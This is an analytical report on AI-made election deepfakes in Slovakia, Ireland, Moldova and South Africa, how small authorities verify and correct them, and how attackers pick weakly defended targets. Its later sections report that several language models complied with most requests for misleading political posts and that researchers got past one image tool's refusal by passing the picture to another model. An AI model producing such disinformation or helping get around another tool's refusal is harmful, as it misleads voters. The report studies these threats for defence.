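On September 28, 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a Slovak-language clip of just over two minutes began to circulate. It combined still photographs with AI-generated voices of Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper *Denník N*. In the clip, the two appeared to discuss rigging the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority.

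*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reconstructs that day in detail, as does *Fake Voices of Europe*, a case study by the International Press Institute and the German newspaper *taz*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:04 | Someone creates the video file |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, posts it on Telegram |
| 15:05 | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on Facebook |
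| About 15:20 | A Facebook user sends Tódová the link |
| 15:58 | *Denník N* posts that the clip is a hoax |
| 16:41 | Police warn of manipulated recordings connected with the election |
| 21:51 | The news agency AFP publishes a full fact-check |

The first denial, from the newspaper, came just under four hours after the clip appeared on Telegram and 53 minutes after it reached Facebook, where it found most of its audience. AFP's check came almost seven hours after the Facebook post. If the clip spread at the speed used in the queue model, reaching half its audience in six hours, about 10 percent of the Facebook audience would have seen it before the newspaper's denial and 54 percent before AFP's check.

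People rather than monitoring software noticed the clip. Robert Barca, the AFP fact-checker who handled it, told Kőváry Sólymos that experts, not Meta, had alerted him. The standard tool for tracking Facebook at the time covered pages, public groups and verified profiles, but the clip spread mainly through personal accounts. Barca also knew of no affordable and reliable way to detect AI-generated audio, so he consulted specialists and pointed out passages where the intonation sounded unnatural.

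Slovak law barred the media from reporting on the election and politicians from commenting on it for 48 hours before the vote, which made it harder to publicise the correction. *Denník N*, the police and AFP all published anyway, but the rule probably kept the story out of many news bulletins. Facebook marked the clip as false that day but didn't remove it, and Marček's post was still up in November. On Telegram, Harabin's post had more than 13,000 views and no warning from a fact-checker.

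Ján Hargaš, who dealt with disinformation for Progressive Slovakia, told IPI that "the damage is done within a few hours; the reaction takes days." The published corrections of this clip took hours, but prosecutors took until January 2024 to decide not to investigate.

### Did the clip decide the result?

Robert Fico's party Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won with 22.9 percent of the vote. Progressive Slovakia came second with just under 18 percent, although exit polls had put it ahead. *The Times* of London asked whether this was the first election "swung by deepfakes", and many later articles treated the clip as proof that AI could decide an election.

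De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, dispute this account. They argue that the exit polls were wrong because Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and were less willing to answer them. The timing also weakens the argument from exit polls. Pollsters interviewed people who had just voted, two days after the clip appeared, so any votes it changed should already have shown up in their figures.

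The size of the clip's audience is another reason for doubt. Barca estimated that the clip had more than 100,000 views, and he mentioned another 30,000 for a single Instagram post. Smer won by about 150,000 votes. To produce that lead by switching votes, the clip would have had to move about 75,000 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, which is more than half the number of counted views. If it only persuaded people who would otherwise have stayed at home, it would have had to bring Smer about 150,000 new voters, which is more than all the counted views. Emails, private messages and word of mouth reached an unknown number of other people, but the clip would still have had to be extraordinarily persuasive.

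De Nadal and Jančárik offer a more ordinary explanation for Fico's victory. Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Pro-Russian websites had been active for over a decade, the war had raised concerns about energy and refugees, and nearly four in five people regarded Russia as a traditional Slavic brother. Many people who believed the clip therefore probably already opposed Šimečka.

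This evidence makes it unlikely that the clip put Smer in first place, but it does not show that the clip had no effect. Fico also needed a smaller ally, the Slovak National Party, to form a majority. That party cleared parliament's 5 percent threshold by fewer than 20,000 votes, so a much smaller shift could have changed the government. Nobody has shown that the clip caused such a shift. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the clip played a key role in bringing out disenchanted voters, but the paper calls its analysis speculative because it lacked data.

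A survey could have helped settle the question by asking voters when they heard the clip, whether they saw a denial and how they had planned to vote. It would have had to begin within days, before the election result altered people's memories.

### The false withdrawal in Ireland

Ireland has about as many people as Slovakia. Three days before its presidential election on October 24, 2025, a fake news bulletin in English appeared on Facebook, YouTube and X. AI versions of two journalists from the public broadcaster, RTÉ, reported that the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, had withdrawn, and an AI version of Connolly confirmed it. The fake political correspondent also said that the vote was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would automatically become president.

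The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reports that the video had almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares on Facebook, where it stayed up for almost 12 hours. Other counts are higher. The Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* mentions tens of thousands of views on both Facebook and X, and The Irish Post reports nearly 200,000, which seems to cover several videos from the same account.

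Carey (2025) reports in *AI deepfake video disrupts Irish presidential race* that Connolly called the video malicious and said she was "absolutely still a candidate". National news organisations carried the denial, and the media regulator reminded Meta of its duties under EU law. The *Irish Times* attributes Meta's action to an inquiry from the *Irish Independent*, while the *Irish Examiner* attributes it to the Electoral Commission. In both versions, Meta acted only after an outside institution contacted it, although the account was called "RTÉ News AI" and its earlier fakes had been online for days.

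The Connolly video was easier to refute than the Slovak clip. Connolly's denial settled the matter because she knew whether she was still running, and anyone could check her answer against the official list of candidates. Šimečka and Tódová could only deny a private conversation, which guilty people would also have done, so checkers had to examine the recording itself.

Connolly had led Humphreys by 38 percent to 20 in a poll published the week before, and she won with about 63 percent of the valid vote. More than 1.6 million people voted, so she would still have won if 30,000 of her supporters had stayed at home. No published evidence shows how many, if any, did.

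Irish checkers had much less success with ordinary falsehoods. EDMO Ireland, a research and fact-checking group, flagged 177 items that appeared to break platforms' own rules, through a special channel the platforms had opened for the election (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026, *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?*).

| Type of item | Flagged | Platforms acted |
|---|---|---|
| Election disinformation | 85 | 13 |
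| Illegal material, mostly photos of ballots | 49 | 49 |
| AI-generated election content | 26 | 13 |
| Harassment and abuse | 13 | 9 |
| Incitement to violence | 2 | 2 |
| Political advertising | 2 | 1 |

The overall rate was 49 percent, but only 30 percent without the illegal material. TikTok took an average of six hours to respond and Meta eight, so reports sent through the channel often got a quick answer but no remedy. Meta left up six versions of a claim that relied on an invented quote from a High Court judge, even though EDMO Ireland had sent them to Meta with a fact-check by Meta's own Irish partner. TikTok removed one of five similar posts claiming that the government had banned candidates from running, and could not explain why it had kept the other four.

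O'Brien and Culloty report that platform staff often seemed unfamiliar with the election. People in Ireland had already noticed and checked the claims, so the weak step was getting what they found to the audience.

### Moldova and South Africa

Moldova, with around 2.4 million people, has faced sustained attempts to influence its elections. The Associated Press reported in March 2024 that a deepfake of the country's pro-Western president, Maia Sandu, had circulated shortly before local elections in November 2023. It showed her endorsing a Russian-friendly party and announcing plans to resign. Sandu won a second term in 2024 and her party kept its majority in 2025, but these results do not show whether the deepfake cost them votes.

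Much of the deception in Moldova did not need AI. InternetUA's *Російський вплив у Європі* ("Russian influence in Europe", 2026) describes how the Moldovan news outlet NordNews sent a former employee, Olga Dolgopoly, into a training programme before the 2025 parliamentary election. An organisation controlled by Ilan Shor, an oligarch convicted in Moldova, had set up the network behind the programme. Participants as young as 16 learned how to manipulate public opinion and how to respond if someone asked for their documents while they were conducting polls. Instructors also discussed repeat voting and explained how to give people vodka and show them how to vote.

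The investigation relied on evidence from chat groups and classes that only participants could see, so a deepfake detector would not have helped. It also required a newsroom that could spare someone for five months, which many small outlets cannot do.

South Africa is a large country, with 29.2 million people registered for its municipal elections in November 2026. At a briefing the week before the vote, Tom Gshlain of the Centre for Analytics and Behavioural Change described a fake video in which Nelson Mandela, who died in 2013, advises people not to vote for the governing ANC (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AI exacerbates election disinformation, say experts*). Gshlain, whose centre monitors Facebook, X and TikTok, said such a fake can cost less to make than a mobile data bundle.

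Anyone who knows that Mandela is dead can tell that he did not record advice about a current election. The video may still have influenced people as satire or as an appeal to his memory, and a correction saying that it is fake does little to undo that influence. Gshlain also mentioned that forgers can fake leaked voice notes in WhatsApp groups. These would be harder to recognise as fake, and his centre's monitoring of public platforms would not normally find them.

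| | Slovakia 2023 | Ireland 2025 | Moldova 2023 | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was faked | Audio of a party leader planning fraud | News bulletin announcing a withdrawal | President announcing plans to resign | Mandela opposing the ANC |
| Language | Slovak | English | Not reported | Not reported |
| Time before vote | 2 days | 3 days | "Shortly" | Not reported |
| First correction | Under 4 hours, by a newspaper | By the next day, by the candidate | Not reported | Not reported |
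| Known views | Over 100,000 | Almost 30,000 on Facebook | Not reported | Not reported |
| Effect on votes | Disputed, not shown | None shown | None shown | None shown |

The gaps in the table do not mean that checkers in Moldova or South Africa were slow. Slovakia and Ireland had journalists and researchers who recorded the fakes in detail, which is itself a sign of verification capacity. These cases are therefore a poor sample, since the worst failures may involve fakes that nobody recorded.

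### Domestic politicians and foreign governments

The Reuters Institute's *What fact-checkers in Central and Eastern Europe learnt*, published in October 2026, collects advice from editors in Bulgaria, Czechia, Hungary, Moldova and Romania. They recommend taking Russian interference seriously but concentrating on domestic actors, who often produce the most viral and damaging campaigns. The editors are well placed to judge this, but they mostly see claims that circulate publicly, so they could miss a secret network like the one in Moldova for months.

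The Slovak clip fits their view. Nobody has identified who made it, but the Slovak politicians Harabin and Marček brought it most of its known audience. Marček's posts alone accounted for about 50,000 views. A foreign forger who can make a convincing recording may still lack the trusting followers that a well-known local politician already has.

The distinction between foreign and domestic can also be misleading. The Carnegie Endowment's *Russian Interference* (2025) argues that Moscow often acts through agents inside the target country, as it may have done in Moldova. On the day the Slovak clip appeared, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of manipulating the election in favour of Šimečka's party. Daniel Milo, then head of the Slovak interior ministry's centre for hybrid threats, saw similarities between the accusation and the clip but could not prove a connection.

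AI probably helps a foreign forger more than a Slovak politician, who needs no help with the language. The source of a fake matters less for the immediate correction, because *Denník N* could deny the conversation without knowing who had invented it.

Fact-checkers face more risk when domestic actors are involved in the deception. The Reuters Institute advises them to prepare for online harassment and to expect politicians to call them censors. An election authority has a similar problem if the party spreading a false claim also controls the authority's budget.

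### Britain's monitoring pilot

The United Kingdom's Electoral Commission piloted an AI system during the May 2026 local elections to find fakes before they spread widely. Its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, described the pilot at a party conference that autumn. According to Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, the system analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten of these to be "really quite misleading", and the commission referred them to social media companies or the police.

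The software accounted for most of the time saved. A person spending ten seconds on each of three million posts would need more than 8,000 hours. Reviewing the 147 flagged items, at an assumed 15 minutes each, takes about 37 hours, or one person's working week. The reviewers rejected 93 percent of the flagged items, but checking those takes little time compared with reading every post. Misleading posts that the software never flagged would be a more serious problem, and Rangarajan gave no estimate of those.

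The commission wants to warn affected candidates within three hours of a fake's first appearance. At the rate of spread assumed in the queue model, the fake would reach 29 percent of its audience in that time, and the candidate would still have to publish a denial. In Slovakia, an ordinary Facebook user alerted Tódová about 15 minutes after the clip reached Facebook, but more than three hours after it appeared on Telegram.

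*Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* (Lepper, 2026) describes a survey in which 30 percent of voters reported seeing AI-made content about a candidate or politician before the same elections. This figure and the ten posts measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. One post can reach a large audience, voters can mistake real footage for AI, and the survey's wording covers harmless jokes as well as lies. The commission also limited itself mainly to claims that could undermine the running of the election and did not judge ordinary disputes between candidates.

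Rangarajan cited the Connolly video as the kind of attack he expected and said that in Britain it would "move a significant amount of votes". The Irish election provides no evidence for that prediction, though a smaller shift in votes could change the result of a closer race. He also doubted that the commission was the right body to do large-scale monitoring and thought others might do it better. The commission also has to protect its own systems, and he said it faces 30,000 to 40,000 cyberattacks a month.

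*Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that ministers rejected a ban on political deepfakes in December 2026 because there was no failsafe way to tell whether AI had made something. The commission can avoid much of this difficulty when a fake concerns the election itself. For example, it knows whether a candidate has withdrawn, so it can correct a false withdrawal announcement without establishing whether AI made it.

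### What a small authority could copy

An authority with five employees could not easily copy the three-hour target. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. The Connolly video circulated overnight, when a small office would normally be closed. A rota for the last week of the campaign would be more realistic, with one person on call each night who is allowed to publish a denial without waiting for a meeting.

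The British pilot's narrow scope is easier for a small authority to copy. The authority can limit itself to false claims about who is standing, who may vote, and when, where and how to vote. It already holds the correct answers, so checking can take minutes. It could prepare short statements before the campaign and leave claims about a politician's private conversations to newsrooms. The Reuters Institute similarly advises fact-checkers to explain complicated procedures, such as postal voting, before false stories about them appear.

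A smaller democracy could learn about fakes without scanning three million posts by giving candidates, reporters, poll workers and the administrators of large chat groups a number to call. This would also cover private groups, which O'Brien and Culloty could not monitor unless a researcher had joined them. People would also report many harmless or partisan posts, so someone would have to triage the calls.

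Even after selection, EDMO Ireland's 177 items amount to four or five a day over the monitoring period, more than community B in the queue model could check. EDMO Ireland shared the work among a university, a fact-checking newsroom and a company that supplied monitoring software. A small authority could seek similar partners. *Safeguarding democratic elections in Central and Eastern Europe* (Zegnál, 2026) offers practical tools for civic groups that want to do this work.

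South Africa's electoral commission has arranged direct contacts at Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. Its chief electoral officer, Sy Mamabolo, says this will allow "instantaneous remedial action", which seems optimistic given how the platforms handled EDMO Ireland's reports. An electoral authority may carry more weight with the platforms than researchers do, and Meta did remove the Connolly video after outsiders complained. The contacts require few resources, but an authority should not rely on them alone to stop a false claim.

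Platforms acted on every illegal item that EDMO Ireland reported. This may be partly because a photo of a ballot is easy to recognise, but a clear law probably helped. A country could prohibit a few specific lies, such as knowingly publishing a false polling date or a false claim that a candidate has withdrawn. Broader laws are riskier. De Nadal and Jančárik warn that several governments have used misinformation laws in ways that weakened independent journalism.

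Ireland's own commission still lacks some of the powers in its founding law. In November 2025, the Irish Examiner's *Presidential election faced online threats amid sustained attacks on democracy worldwide* reported that the government had not yet brought part of that law into force.

The authority also needs a way to reach voters. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of Coimisiún Toghcháin, Ireland's Electoral Commission, records that staff gave 79 broadcast interviews and visited colleges, a music festival and a ploughing championship. The commission's website had only 47,525 views on polling day, in a country with more than three million voters. In its survey, 77 percent of people had heard about the election on television or radio, so having a producer's phone number may help an authority issue an urgent denial more than a better website would.

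Few small authorities could match that campaign, but they could ask people with an established audience to pass on corrections. The Reuters Institute recommends local influencers, social workers and respected people in rural areas. The authority would have to recruit them before the election campaign so that they can recognise a genuine message.

### Is smallness the cause?

How well a country responds to a fake depends on more than its size. Slovakia and Ireland each have about 5.4 million people, and corrections appeared in both countries well before the vote, but the two fakes spread under very different conditions. The Slovak clip accused people of a secret crime, politicians promoted it, and many voters already expected fraud. The Irish video made a claim that one candidate could disprove in a sentence, and she had a large lead.

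Small countries face higher fixed costs per voter. Suppose a monitoring system costs €1 million a year wherever it operates. That is 2 cents per voter in a country with 50 million voters, but €2 per voter in one with 500,000. Countries can spread the cost by sharing systems, as EU members partly do through the European Digital Media Observatory, whose 14 hubs, including EDMO Ireland, cover 27 countries.

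Language can affect verification capacity more than population does. Ireland could use tools built for English, the world's best-served language. Slovakia needed fact-checking in Slovak, but a national newspaper and an AFP fact-checker worked in that language. Telugu has more than ten times as many speakers as Ireland has people, but X has almost no volunteer notes in Telugu. India's election authority is far larger than Ireland's, but that does not guarantee a quick correction in every language Indian voters use.

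A small language community can benefit from having its own state. The government normally publishes election rules in the national language, and broadcasters and courts use it too. Ireland even requires its Electoral Commission to do 20 percent of its advertising in Irish, which most residents do not speak daily. A language minority of the same size inside a large country may have none of these institutions, as in the invented case.

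Government policy can also reduce verification capacity, regardless of a country's population or language. According to IPI, Fico's government dissolved Slovakia's public broadcaster after the 2023 election and replaced it with one under tight government control. If a similar clip appeared before the next election, *Denník N* could still deny it within the hour, but voters who rely on public television might not hear the denial.

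## How attackers choose among unequally defended targets

A government that weakens its public broadcaster makes the next fake more damaging. It may also make a fake more likely, if forgers look for places where nobody will correct their fakes. A threat model has to treat these effects separately, because the first raises the chance that an attempt succeeds and the second raises the number of attempts.

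### The payoff from one attack

Gary Becker's 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment* treated offenders as people who weigh what they expect to gain against what they expect to lose. For deception, a simple version is

payoff = value × chance of success − cost

Value is what a success is worth to the attacker, in the same units as the cost. The table compares two hypothetical targets for a foreign forger.

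| Target | Value | Chance of success | Cost without AI | Payoff without AI | Cost with AI | Payoff with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large country | 100 | 0.1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Small-language region | 10 | 0.6 | 7 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

Without AI, the region costs more to attack because the forger has to find and pay someone who writes the language, and only the large country is worth attacking. With AI, the large country is still the better target, but the region is now worth attacking too, which is a case of target uplift.

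Weak checking does attract the attack in this example. If the region's checkers were as good as the large country's, the forger's chance of success there would be 0.1 and the payoff with AI would be zero. Without AI, an attack would have had a positive payoff only if that chance exceeded 0.7, so the cost of writing in the language protected the region despite its weak checkers.

The example assumes that the forger knows all these numbers, that AI changes only the costs, and that the forger can afford every profitable attack. A forger with a limited budget would compare returns. With AI, each unit spent brings back 10 in the large country and 6 in the region, so a forger who could repeat the attack on the large country indefinitely at that rate would never attack the region. Someone would attack the region only if returns in the large country fell far enough, or if they had a particular interest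 in the region, as a neighbouring government or a local politician might.

### Displacement

Criminologists call it displacement when offenders who are blocked from committing one crime commit another instead. Thomas Reppetto's 1976 article *Crime Prevention and the Displacement Phenomenon* pointed out that offenders can switch to another time, place, target, method or type of crime.

Suppose the large country hires more fact-checkers and cuts the forger's chance of success from 10 percent to 3. Without AI, both targets now have a payoff of −1, so the forger gives up. With AI, attacks are cheaper and the payoff is 2 for the large country and 5 for the region, so the forger moves to the region. The large country's extra fact-checking then displaces the attack instead of deterring it, which leaves the region worse off.

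Ordinary criminals switch targets or places less than we would expect from this arithmetic. In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects. They found displacement in 26 percent of their observations and the opposite, a benefit that spread to neighbouring places or targets, in 27 percent. But a propagandist with good translation software has less reason to keep to familiar targets than burglars, who tend to work in areas they know. Benefits can spread in fact-checking too, since people can reuse a published check in other languages.

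Attackers move between AI tools. When the Brennan Center asked Runway's image tool for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Ahmed reports that the researchers then gave the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back. All Eyes On Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes a man who ran Russian influence campaigns in the Central African Republic and had invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, each a little over €20 a month. If one company had banned him, he would still have had the other subscription.

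Some attackers return after being banned. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes a likely Iranian operation that resumed using ChatGPT after an earlier ban and posted comments about American, British, Irish and Venezuelan politics. Attackers could also plausibly abandon one population because its checkers had improved and turn to another, but there is no documented example of this so far.

### Dividing scarce checkers

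A platform or donor that supports checkers in several places must decide how to divide them, knowing that attackers may respond. Researchers model this problem as a security game. The idea goes back to Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 book *Marktform und Gleichgewicht*, in which one firm commits to a level of output and a rival then reacts. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm's *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* showed how to calculate the best commitment when the leader can randomise. Los Angeles International Airport began using this approach in 2007 to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols. In 2009, Christopher Kiekintveld and colleagues' *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* extended the approach to problems with many targets and defenders.

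Take the two targets above, with AI, and add one team of experts that stops every attack in the place it is covering. Before subtracting costs, an attack on an uncovered target is worth 10 to the forger in the large country and 6 in the region. If the team spends a share *c* of its time on the large country and the rest on the region, it does best by making the two equally unattractive:

10 × (1 − *c*) = 6 × *c*

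The solution is *c* = 0.625, so the team should spend 62.5 percent of its time on the large country and 37.5 percent on the region, switching unpredictably. This lowers the forger's best payoff from 9 to 2.75. If the team had only 40 percent of its time available, it should spend all of that time on the large country, which would otherwise remain the forger's better target.

That result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to help small communities on a small budget, but it depends on the defender losing exactly what the forger gains. The region's value of 10 is its worth to the forger, and a lost vote or a missed vaccination may matter far more to the people who live there. A defender who shares their view should give the region at least slightly more than 37.5 percent, so that the forger prefers the large country. The region should probably get a good deal more than that, because real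 forgers misjudge their chances.

Often nobody makes this decision. Newsrooms in the large country hire fact-checkers for their own audience, and if the fact-checkers' success pushes attacks toward the region, the newsrooms bear none of the damage.

### The invented journalists

AI companies' reports on misuse offer some evidence of which targets attackers choose. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that nearly 100 articles appeared under their names in about a dozen outlets, mostly small and midsize ones. One had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to write pitches to editors and to improve long articles about the conflict between the United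 States and Iran.

One column reached the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly in Florida, through PeaceVoice, a service that had supplied the paper for years. According to *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026), the publisher trusted PeaceVoice and did not check who the author was. PeaceVoice did not know who the author was either, and it later tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. An editor who looked the writer up would have found social media profiles and earlier articles that the operation had also produced.

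The list of outlets includes only those whose editors said yes, so it does not show whether the Iranians sought out outlets with weak checks. The list would look the same if the operators had also pitched to every large newspaper in the United States and been refused. A count of rejected pitches would help to separate the two explanations.

The weakness in this case also had little to do with language or poverty, since the articles were in English and were about American policy. The articles did not have to contain anything false, either. Mina points out that a column could make a legitimate criticism while hiding who had commissioned it. Such a column would pass an ordinary fact-check, so the editor would have needed to verify who the writer was.

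Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago to write text that read as authentic. In this case, AI made it easier to attack a rich, well-covered country. The same happens in fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to sound less obviously foreign, including one network that often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine. The payoff example, in which AI helps most with the small language, may therefore exaggerate how much AI shifts attackers toward weakly defended places.

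### Do models help more in some languages?

Attackers could also favor particular populations if AI models more readily produced false claims about those populations. In *Anecdoctoring*, Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) measured how often four models from 2024 complied with requests for misleading social media posts based on false stories that had circulated locally.

| Model | English, US | Spanish, US | English, India | Hindi, India |
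|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 88% | 88% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 97% | 95% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 55% | 86% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 18% | 36% | 39% |

The two GPT models refused so rarely in any language that an attacker would gain almost nothing by targeting a different population. The Llama models' safeguards were stronger in Spanish than in English, the opposite of what one would expect if their strength depended only on the amount of training data. Refusals most often involved public health, but those for India also clustered around religious conflict, and those for the United States around foreign wars and public figures.

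One result conflicts with this. Llama 3.1 8B, the best defended of the four models, complied far more often in Hindi than in the other languages when the researchers asked it for news headlines instead of posts. Cuevas and colleagues suggest that the languages looked alike mainly because the models had few defences in any of them, and that stronger safeguards would allow larger differences. If so, companies that improve their safeguards mostly in English could create a gap between languages that barely existed in 2024.

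The study included no low-resource language, where the Dual Curse would predict fewer refusals but also poorer work. It also measured whether models complied, which is weak evidence of whether a Hindi speaker would believe the result. Quality strongly affects the payoff. If clumsy writing cut the forger's chance of success in the small-language region from 60 percent to 10 percent, the attack would only break even.

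### Value, price and audience

Leaked documents from Politology, a Russian influence network also known as "the Company", give a rare view of an attacker's reasoning. All Eyes On Wagner's *A new chef in the kitchen* (2026) describes a strategy paper in which the network hoped to gain new allies in UN General Assembly votes, new markets for fuel, food and weapons, and influence over how the world talks about Western neocolonialism. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, so the Central African Republic counts for as much there as India. A small state can therefore be worth much more to an attacker than its population suggests. A language minority without its own state gains no extra value by this reasoning.

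The Central African Republic is the best candidate for a country targeted because its defences were weak. Forbidden Stories' *The Propaganda Machine* reports that Russia tested its methods there and later repeated them across the Sahel. Limited fact-checking presumably made the country a convenient place to practise, as did a friendly government and the presence of Wagner mercenaries, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. Ephrem Yalike, a journalist now living in exile, told Forbidden Stories that he received threats after he turned against the Russian network, which had paid him €45 an article.

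Politics explains the choice of Argentina better. Forbidden Stories' *Ghost journalists, cash and Kremlin scripts* attributes the network's arrival in February 2024 to President Javier Milei's support for Ukraine and to the country's political instability. According to The Rio Times' *Leaked Documents Expose Russia’s Propaganda Network Across Latin America*, the network spent about $280,000 on roughly 250 articles in more than 20 Argentine outlets, or about $1,100 per article.

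Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine* found payments for coverage of up to $600 in Benin, $2,500 in Argentina and $10,000 for an article on Libya. An attacker who wanted only the cheapest coverage would have bought it only in Benin. These prices reverse the order of costs in the payoff example, where the small target was the expensive one. The example's order fits a foreigner working alone, but a network that can hire local journalists may find a small, poor country cheap even without AI.

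The network often spent more than $300,000 a month on placing articles, far more than the €20 a chatbot subscription costs. In 2024, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said in KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* that AI helped with volume and translation but not with distribution. Pitching articles as freelance work by the invented journalists partly got around this problem.

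Even a place with few checkers can be a poor target if the attacker can't reach an audience there. OpenAI (2025) followed up on an operation that ran a brand called Newstop Africa. Its main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts appeared to have more than four retweets. Its YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views, but OpenAI saw no sign of reshares or media citations. Suppose the region's 60 percent in the payoff example is only the chance that nobody corrects a story in time, and that one story in ten finds an audience. The chance of success is then 6 percent, and the attack loses money even with AI.

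Many operations still target large countries. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably based in China, that campaigned against new data centres in the United States and also targeted Chinese people living abroad. The network "achieved basically nothing", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*. In 2024, OpenAI found its users trying to influence elections in the United States, India and the European Union, as well as Rwanda, according to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI*.

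These cases suggest that attackers usually choose a country for its value to them and then look for an easy way in. Weak checking probably influences which outlet they use more than which country they attack. The Central African Republic may be an exception, and there may be others among places that nobody monitors.

### Stories that cross borders

Attackers can use an easy target in one country to reach people in another. Operators described in the Russian half of OpenAI's October report claimed to have posed as the education authority in Lima, Peru, and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Ukrainian nationalists admire Bandera, but many Poles revile him because his movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. Some schools complied and sent back photographs, according to the operators' reports, as summarised by Lautman (2026) in *OpenAI Disrupts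 Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. A Peruvian outlet covered one such event. A Polish report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

Polish reporters and fact-checkers, however good, would have found that the event had taken place. The email that prompted it was forged, and the people best placed to discover that were in Lima, where a school secretary could have telephoned the education office.

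OpenAI rated this operation 5 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, the highest rating it had given, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Iranian operation's articles got a 4 and its social media comments a 2. Across the 30 operations OpenAI has exposed, those that placed material in real outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. The Russian operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their account of the Peruvian emails calls for some caution, although the press stories are real. Nothing indicates that they chose Peru because its schools or newsrooms were easy to fool.

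Spillover can change the payoff considerably. Suppose a story that succeeds in the small-language region has a 10 percent chance of later succeeding in the large country, where success is worth 100. The region's value to the forger doubles from 10 to 20, and its payoff with AI rises from 5 to 11, above the large country's 9. A 7 percent chance would be enough to make the region the better target. Even without AI, a 2 percent chance would make the region worth attacking. No one has measured how often planted stories cross borders like this, so the real figure could be above or below these thresholds.

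Spillover also changes how the team of experts should divide its time. With a 10 percent chance of spillover, an attack on the region when the team isn't covering it is worth 12 to the forger before costs, compared with 10 for the large country. The region's share of the team's time rises from 37.5 percent to about 55 percent, and newsrooms in the large country have a selfish reason to help pay for that time.

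## Why incident counts mislead and how capacity could be measured

Incident counts can mislead about whether attackers prefer weakly defended places, because an incident enters a database only if someone notices it, checks it and reports it. The count therefore depends on verification capacity. Suppose two places each suffer 100 incidents in a year, and people detect and report 80 percent of them in one place and 10 percent in the other. The database then records 80 incidents in the first place and 10 in the second, so the place with less capacity looks eight times safer.

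*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and get it to someone who will report it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. If 90 percent of incidents pass each filter, about 53 in 100 reach the database, but if only 60 percent pass each one, about 5 in 100 do.

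Mengesha and colleagues recommend looking at trends, because a constant bias cancels out when researchers compare two periods. This works only while capacity is stable. Suppose the first place loses its newspapers, so its detection rate falls from 80 to 40 percent, while incidents rise from 100 to 150. The recorded count drops from 80 to 60, a 25 percent decline, even though incidents rose by 50 percent. If the second place hires fact-checkers and its detection rate rises from 10 to 30 percent, its recorded count triples even if the number of incidents stays the same.

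### Surfshark's election deepfakes

Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, used news reports to compile one of the most recent counts. *Surge in election-related deepfakes* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company had found 235 incidents in 46 countries by October 2026, 87 of them (37 percent) in the United States. India had 19, South Korea 16, Taiwan 13 and the United Kingdom 10.

The United States has about 20 times as many recorded incidents per person as India, although Surfshark's *Global map* (2025) cites an estimate that Indian parties spent $50 million on AI-generated content for the 2024 election. Slovakia, with five incidents, has more than three times the US rate. It may attract more fakes, or its journalists may document them well.

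The United States would probably have a high incident count even if reporting were perfect. It holds many elections, including primaries and local races, and their results matter to foreign governments. AI tools also work best in English. But the country has more reporters who write about deepfakes, and the count alone is not enough to separate the effect of their coverage from these other causes.

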